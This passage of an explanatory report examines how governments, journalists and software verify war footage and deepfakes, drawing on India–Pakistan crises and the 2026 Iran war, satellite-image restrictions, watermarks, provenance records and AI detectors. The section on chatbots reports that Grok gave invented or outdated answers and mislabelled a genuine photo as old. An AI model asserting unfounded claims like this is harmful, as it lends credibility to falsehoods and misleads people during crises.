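International inspectors can provide evidence that people outside the dispute trust, but they are usually too slow to guide decisions during a crisis, as in Ukraine in 2022. They also need access, and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors have no right to enter Pakistan's nuclear weapons sites, so they couldn't have looked for a bomb crater at Kirana Hills. Inspectors are more useful after a crisis, when their findings can help prevent a false story from being used as an excuse for the next one.

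### Lies on the line

A rival may lie over a hotline, as Pakistan did in 1999. V. P. Malik, India's army chief at the time, wrote that Pakistan showed "feigned ignorance" on the DGMO line about its soldiers' intrusion into Indian territory. In May 2025 Pakistan's military publicly denied its drone attacks for two days. A government therefore can't count on a rival to be honest, especially when the rival is trying to surprise it.

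A denial is weak evidence because innocent and guilty governments both have reason to give one. In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, a government sees a video of enemy missile launchers and thinks there is a 29% chance that they have moved. It calls the enemy government, which denies moving them. If an innocent government would always deny it and a guilty one would do so nine times in ten, the chance falls only to 27%.

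An offer is much stronger evidence of innocence if a liar would find it hard to make. Suppose the enemy instead offers to leave its launchers in the open until a satellite can count them. If innocent governments would make such an offer 80% of the time and guilty ones 10%, the chance that the enemy is guilty falls from 29% to about 5%. But launchers in the open are easy to bomb, so an innocent government that fears an attack may not make the offer. Ukraine could safely invite inspectors in 2022 because it didn't rely on the sites in question for defense.

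Calls between the two armies can be informative even when one side lies. Malik found the 1999 calls useful because Pakistan's tone changed from ignorance to a wish to defuse the situation once India began using air power. Sethi adds that both armies have often doubted what the other tells them but still benefit from talking regularly. An officer who has spoken to the same counterpart every Tuesday for a year may notice when the counterpart's answers change, and can compare them with sensor data.

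### Proposals for governments

Several writers want new channels for reporting fakes. *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia*, an opinion piece in Modern Diplomacy by a doctoral researcher in Islamabad, proposes a hotline for India and Pakistan to report suspected deepfakes, along with joint fact-checking and shared technical standards. It suggests building these into existing military and diplomatic contacts.

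The best part of the idea is that it uses existing contacts. India and Pakistan already had enough phone lines in March 2022 but failed to use them. A separate line for fakes would probably sit idle until a crisis, when its staff would not know each other. The DGMOs could instead agree on a short procedure for their weekly call and practise it. The procedure should cover both old and AI-generated footage, but only for a few kinds of claim, such as launches, moving missile forces, strikes on nuclear sites and statements by leaders. Otherwise, thousands of trivial clips would overwhelm the officers.

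Such a procedure would still depend on each government wanting to correct the record. India had little reason to quickly correct a video that made its air force look good. Both sides would have more reason to correct a fake launch order, since either might suffer if the other believed it.

Joint fact-checking would be harder. Pakistan might have to reveal where its launchers really were to prove that a video of them was false. The Modern Diplomacy article also suggests that the countries could share a version of Vastav AI, an Indian deepfake detector, but Pakistani officers would have little reason to trust an Indian tool during a crisis with India. A joint team could more easily check harmless details, such as whether a clip was already online last year.

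CISS, a think tank in Islamabad, published an opinion piece in August 2026 calling for states to be able to confirm or challenge AI-generated content within minutes rather than hours. It also recommends a verification and response cell in Pakistan and common protocols for the region. The cell is more practical than the protocols because Pakistan could set it up without India's agreement. But India would need a reason to believe the cell, and a quick official denial that proved wrong would make later ones less useful.

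In a broader proposal from SIPRI, Wan calls on states to update their existing tools for preventing and managing crises to cover cyberspace, outer space and information as well as land, sea and air. Many of the older tools are in poor condition. Two have collapsed or deteriorated along with relations between Russia and the West: the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation planes over each other, and the Vienna Document, under which European states exchange military information.

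Even wary neighbours can update an agreement. In 2021 Norway and Russia extended their agreement on incidents at sea to cover remotely operated deep-sea vehicles and a larger area, but that was before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Wan doesn't specify what an updated agreement would say about false footage. It could include a promise not to impersonate the other side's leaders or forge its military orders. That promise would bind governments but not the hoaxers and profit-seekers who also make such material.

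Even modest updates to agreements can be hard to make. Two years after the BrahMos accident, India and Pakistan still had no agreement to announce cruise missile tests. The Stimson Center explains that India presents its cruise missiles as non-nuclear and feared that such a deal would equate them with ballistic missiles. A deal would also have looked like a concession to Pakistan's criticism. Agreements about false footage could meet similar resistance, because signing one might look like admitting to having spread it.

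The most promising reform is a staff rule against acting on public footage alone, which each government could adopt without the agreement of others. A clip could prompt a call to a commander or a request for a satellite picture, but raising an alert or using force would require at least one independent official source. This would apply the logic of the two-sensor rule to social media. Staff would also have to identify the clip behind each claim in a briefing, so that leaders wouldn't mistake several reports of one video for independent confirmation.

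A rule that governments must confirm a video before acting on it may leave their aircraft exposed when the video is real and arrives before any other evidence. The rule could still allow minor precautions that the other side can't see, such as calling crews back from leave. A panelist quoted in the Federation of American Scientists report argues that delay can calm a crisis, because diplomacy and other human channels make states move more slowly and with more restraint.

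Leaders and their staff can also ignore a rule, as Zardari's staff did in 2008. Regular drills might make that less likely, especially if they include the president or prime minister as well as the officers who answer the phones.

Checking individual clips would do less to counter the gradual influence of false footage. The Stanley Foundation thinks disinformation is most likely to affect a nuclear decision in the earlier phases of a crisis, by shaping how a leader sees the enemy. A president who has spent weeks watching fake footage of atrocities may receive an accurate report that the enemy's launchers haven't moved and still believe they soon will.

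## Public verification by journalists, satellites and software

Reporters check war footage against public material such as maps, shadows and satellite images because they can't phone the captain of an aircraft carrier or see a government's radar data. Their best checks are very accurate, but most come too late for a leader who has to decide within hours.

### How investigators check a video

One of the most thorough checks of 2026 concerned a genuine video. On 28 February, a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed about 175 people, and at first it was unclear who was responsible. Iran's semi-official Mehr news agency later released a short video of a missile hitting a building beside the school.

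Investigators usually begin by running screenshots of a clip through a reverse image search to find earlier copies. PolitiFact (2026) compared a video of a huge explosion, supposedly in Iran, with one the BBC had uploaded in August 2015, after a chemical warehouse blew up in Tianjin, China. When Maria Flannery of Eurovision News Spotlight checked a TikTok clip showing Baghdad in 2003, the search led to a CNN page with a broken video player, so she looked through archives by hand until she found the original, according to the outlet's *Fact-Check Dispatch*. Someone had probably added the voices of shocked bystanders to the TikTok version to make it more convincing.

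If a search finds no earlier copies, the clip may be new, or the copies may be in private chats. Investigators then try to work out where it was filmed. Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, first located the Minab video. PolitiFact reports that Bellingcat's researchers compared trees, walls, power poles and cables in the video with satellite images. NPR's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) placed the camera in a housing development under construction across the street, and found that a sign at a clinic entrance matched what was known about the compound. Frankel (2026) describes a similar check by the Associated Press, which matched a flat-roofed building, power lines and vehicles.

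NPR also thought the video was authentic because AI-generated war videos rarely contain details of a specific place, unless the place is a famous landmark. This clue may become less reliable, since a faker could give a video generator a real photograph of the street.

Matching landmarks is also one of the best ways to expose a false caption. One clip supposedly showed an American airbase in Saudi Arabia "burnt to ashes". Full Fact noticed a roof with "unicef" written on it and matched the scene to a road in a Yemeni port, where someone had filmed the clip in 2024.

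Shadows in a video can show what time of day it was filmed. A shadow points away from the sun, and the online tool SunCalc gives the sun's position at any hour for a particular place and date. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* used SunCalc to estimate that the missile video was filmed between 1:30 and 2:30 p.m. Another video of the attack and a clip of the school already smouldering both seem to have been filmed between 10:30 and 11:30 a.m.

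Shadows are much less useful for finding the date. The sun follows almost the same path over Minab on 28 February as in mid-October, and repeats it every year. Shadows can therefore show that a video is from the wrong hour or season, but not that it is from the wrong year. Weather records help check the year, because a clear sky in a clip rules out a day of heavy rain. GoTranscript's *BBC Explains How It Verifies Viral News Videos (Full Transcript)* recommends using both shadows and weather records.

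Investigators then compare the clip with other footage. Trevor Ball, a Bellingcat researcher, identified the missile as a Tomahawk, and Bellingcat compared the clip with footage of a Tomahawk over Tehran. Of the countries fighting, only the United States has Tomahawks.

If Bellingcat's times are right, though, the missile in the video didn't hit the school, which had already been burning for at least two hours. The video is evidence that the United States attacked the same compound that day. That makes it likely that an American missile also hit the school, but confirming this requires other evidence. Satellite images provided some, indicating that a precision weapon had struck the building. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* argues that without such images, the world might have had only governments' conflicting accounts to weigh.

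The last step is to ask someone who was there, which was difficult in Iran because the government had imposed a near-total communications blackout. Sometimes asking a company is enough. In June 2025, social media users shared flight-tracking screenshots as proof that cargo planes had brought Chinese weapons to Iran. The tracking service, Flightradar24, told France 24 that the planes' positions over Iran were only estimates of where they were heading.

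Governments can make it harder to check footage with people near the scene. During the conflict of May 2025, India ordered X to block access within the country to about 8,000 accounts, many of them belonging to influential Pakistanis, according to the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* (2025). People in India therefore had fewer contacts in Karachi whom they could ask whether the city was on fire.

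The Minab investigation appears to have been right that the United States was responsible for the strike. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) notes that many news organisations later reported that an American military inquiry had reached the same conclusion. But NPR published its check on 9 March, nine days after the strike, and Bellingcat's analysis of the shadows followed on 27 March. Fakes appear much faster than this. Eurovision News Spotlight estimates that journalists have about 30 minutes after a major event before large numbers of old videos start to circulate, and says that this time is getting shorter.

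Simple cases are quicker to verify. BOOM traced the Philadelphia clip from the Karachi story in less than 18 hours. Its managing editor, Jency Jacob, told the Reuters Institute that in a crisis BOOM tries to release findings before the full article is ready. Readers would stop trusting BOOM if it made many errors.

### Satellite images as a check

Satellites can photograph places that reporters can't reach. Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, has more than 200 satellites that can photograph most of the world's land once a day, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review. Comparing pictures taken before and after a supposed attack can show whether a roof has collapsed or a fuel tank has burned. In 2019 Reuters used this method on the camp that India said it had bombed, and found no holes in the roofs and no scorch marks.

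The images can also reveal damage that a government hasn't described. On 2 March 2026 CNN published a picture of a smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had just killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the attack.

Satellites are less reliable for checking movement. A picture can show that launchers have left their base, but not where they went or why. If a convoy sets off after one of Planet's daily pictures and hides before the next, Planet may miss it. A lack of pictures is therefore weak evidence that a video of a convoy is false.

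Iranian media close to the state published satellite pictures of damage to American bases. The Washington Post then checked whether they were genuine, in the most ambitious verification effort of the war. Its reporters located 128 of the pictures and compared 109 with images from Sentinel-2, a European science satellite, according to *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026). They also laid the Iranian pictures over the latest high-resolution images they had from Planet.

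The Iranian pictures seemed to be real. In all, the Post found damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than the public had known about. Older Planet images showed ten damaged structures that were missing from Iran's pictures. A country at war can be a useful source if someone can check its evidence against an independent record, but it still chooses which pictures to release.

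### Fabricated and withheld images

AI has made satellite images easier to fake. One example is the Tehran Times' edited image of a supposed radar site in Qatar. An old genuine image can expose such a fake, but finding out what the site looks like now requires a new one. New satellite images of the Middle East became hard to get in 2026.

CJR describes Planet's growing restrictions, and the table adds later reports.

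| Date in 2026 | Restriction |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Planet delays new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days |
| 11 March | Planet extends the delay to 14 days and adds all of Iran |
| 4 April | Planet withholds images of the region indefinitely, including those taken since about 9 March |
| 5 July | A trade publication reports that Planet has restored its Middle East images |
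| 13 July | The EU orders a 24-hour delay on Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data for part of the Gulf of Oman |
| November | Reports describe restrictions over much of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon |

Planet said it imposed the April hold because the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold pictures of the conflict, according to Shakil (2026) of Reuters. The July entry comes from SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), published two days before the United States resumed its attacks on Iran. The European delay also followed an American request, made on 26 May, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026). The decision by the Council of the EU (2026) covers only a specific area of the Gulf of Oman.

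*US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), which summarises a New York Times opinion video, reports that the November restrictions on satellite imagery included places where American forces are not officially stationed. On 30 November, the Hungarian edition of Euronews reported in *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) that Planet's limits also affected southern Lebanon, where the images help people assess damage to civilian areas.

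The US government has mostly asked satellite companies to restrict images rather than ordering them to. American companies need a federal licence, which lets the government order them to withhold images for national security, but CJR reports that it has never formally used this power. Three industry sources told Breaking Defense (2026) that officials had quietly urged companies to limit access voluntarily. Planet's main American competitor, Vantor, also restricted its images but said nobody in Washington had explicitly asked it to. Both companies have large government contracts, which give them good reason to agree to such requests.

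American officials fear that Iran could use satellite images to attack American forces. The fear is reasonable, since an image taken after an attack can show whether the missiles missed and where to aim next. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* argues that Iran did use commercial images for targeting, along with images that China and Russia probably supplied. But CJR found no evidence that any of the commercial images came from American companies, and Iran has other sources. Lieber Institute's *From Imagery to Targeting* (2026) describes how MizarVision, a Chinese company, published images and analysis of American force movements during the war.

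Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem, but that he wasn't sure an indefinite delay was necessary. He guessed that the real reason was embarrassment over what the images had revealed. The government may have had both motives.

Even a short delay can make images useless during a crisis. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, so a 14-day hold on images would have lasted until well after the ceasefire. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told the Columbia Journalism Review that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people still disagree about what happened.

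Investigators have found some substitutes. Airbus sells sharp images for a few hundred dollars each, and Bellingcat used radar data from Sentinel-1 to map damage across Iran and the Gulf. Old pictures still help investigators work out where a video was filmed. But Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, told GIJN that without recent images, his team has to qualify its findings more carefully. A blurry European picture might disprove a claim that a whole base has burned down, but it couldn't show whether one antenna is broken.

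The delays could also make it harder for people outside government to check nuclear claims, such as rumours of an Iranian bomb. Inspectors can't verify Iran's enriched uranium, so commercial satellite pictures of its nuclear sites are one of the few independent sources left. In early March, Vantor said its satellites had photographed rebuilding at several Iranian nuclear and missile facilities.

Some governments are buying their own satellites. Kelevitch counts five that China launched for Pakistan between January 2025 and April 2026, including Pakistan's first with radar. They could help Pakistan check reports about Indian forces without relying on an American company, but the Pakistani public would still depend on what the government chose to release.

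### Watermarks and provenance records

Several tools test whether AI made a picture. One is SynthID, a watermark that Google's AI models add to the pictures they generate. It is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that people can't see but Google's software can detect. According to Eurovision News Spotlight, the Spanish fact-checkers at VerificaRTVE used SynthID to confirm that Google's AI had made the picture of a bloodstained schoolbag that Iran's embassy in Austria published.

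If SynthID finds its watermark, that is strong evidence that a Google tool made or edited the picture. If it finds nothing, the picture could still come from an AI generator that doesn't use SynthID. A watermark can also lead people to dismiss real evidence, because someone might have used Google's AI to sharpen a genuine photograph of an attack.

Visible watermarks are easier to remove. In June 2025 a popular account shared a cropped, low-resolution copy of a video that appeared to show missiles hitting Tel Aviv. Radio-Canada's reporters found other copies that still showed the logo of Google's Veo video generator.

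Provenance records help honest people prove where their footage came from. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. A camera that supports it attaches a record of when and how it took the picture. The camera also calculates a short code from the image data and signs the record with a secret key. If anyone later changes the picture, the code no longer matches, unless they use software that adds the edit to the record and signs it again.

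In January 2025 the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada and Britain published guidance recommending these records. A screenshot doesn't carry the record, and many websites remove it when people upload a file. The guidance therefore suggests combining records with watermarks and digital fingerprints, which can help people recover a lost record.

A signed date could expose an old clip with a new caption, which the AI-focused tools can't do. But most war footage has no such record, and its absence proves nothing, since a person filming in Minab with an ordinary phone wouldn't have had one. Even a valid record doesn't prove that a caption is true. Someone could use a C2PA camera to film a screen showing a fake video, and the recording would be correctly signed.

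### AI detectors

AI detectors look for statistical traces that generators leave in pictures or sound. VerificaRTVE ran a video of supposed Iranian missile forces through a detector called Decopy.AI, which rated it AI-generated with 95.94% confidence. That number is the program's own score and doesn't mean the program is right 96% of the time.

Independent tests give a better idea of how often detectors are wrong. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024, along with genuine material. The best commercial video detector was right about 78% of the time, and free detectors did much worse than they had in earlier laboratory tests. Both the detectors and the fakes have changed since, so current accuracy could be higher or lower.

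A detector with 78% accuracy can be wrong about more than half of the clips it flags. If 20 of 100 clips are AI-generated, and the detector is right 78% of the time about both real and generated clips, it would flag about 16 generated clips and about 18 real ones.

Fact-checkers can reduce such errors by using several tools along with other evidence. In May 2025 BOOM ran the audio from videos of Modi and two of his ministers through several detectors on Deepfake-o-meter, a free service from the University at Buffalo. Using several detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. If developers trained them all on similar fakes, a new voice generator might fool all of them.

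Even a perfect AI detector would miss most false footage. It would correctly identify the video of the Tianjin explosion as real, but the caption would still be false. It would also have passed more than four in five of the false videos in the Israel Internet Association's count from June 2025. Seeing a clip pass an AI test might even make people more likely to believe its caption.

### Chatbots as fact-checkers

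Many people check a video by asking a chatbot. In May 2025, when Indian channels reported an invasion of Pakistan and the destruction of Karachi port, users asked Grok whether the reports were true. Uzair Rizvi, a fact-checker in Delhi, told the Reuters Institute that Grok often gave invented or outdated answers, which made the false reports more credible.

A month later the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, studied about 130,000 posts on X from the start of the war between Israel and Iran. It found that Grok struggled to recognise AI-generated footage. Grok gave contradictory answers about the video of a ruined Ben-Gurion airport and sometimes said the airport was in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran.

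Grok made the opposite mistake in March 2026 with the genuine photograph of the destroyed school in Minab. According to VerificaRTVE, users claimed it came from a 2021 attack in Kabul, and Grok wrongly labelled it as old, based on posts that gave no evidence or source.

That error suggests a basic weakness in chatbots that look for evidence in recent posts. They will find plenty of posts from people spreading the false story, and in the first hour there may be little else. A chatbot can't phone someone in the town or measure the shadows unless it has been given the right tools. It could still be useful for suggesting landmarks or translating a sign, because a person can check the answer.

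### Whether officials use public checks

Intelligence agencies have long used public material. American agencies began monitoring foreign broadcasts in 1941, and the CIA's Open Source Enterprise now collects and analyses public information. Its analysts probably see much of the same footage as journalists. Governments also buy commercial satellite images. In 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to images that the US government had bought, as part of a pause in aid.

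In May 2025, Indian government agencies posted their own fact-checks on X, but several Indian news outlets ignored them, according to an Indian network of women journalists. The government also showed pictures of the damage at press conferences after its first strikes. Jacob thinks this briefly reduced demand for fakes in India because people felt they had seen what happened.

Officials can also be selective about which public evidence they accept. When reporters asked about the Minab school, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said, "Open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen." But after a deadly strike on a sports hall in Lamerd, also in Iran, the United States said video evidence suggested that an Iranian missile could have hit it. BBC Verify reported that six weapons experts disputed that claim. Both positions made the US government look less to blame.

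These examples show that governments collect public evidence and use it in arguments, but not that a leader has ever held back from an attack because a journalist exposed a fake. Trump asked a general about the burning carrier, and NATO had radar data on the missile that landed in Poland, so both had sources other than public verification. An aide may well have read a fact-check before telling a minister to ignore a video, but such conversations rarely become public.
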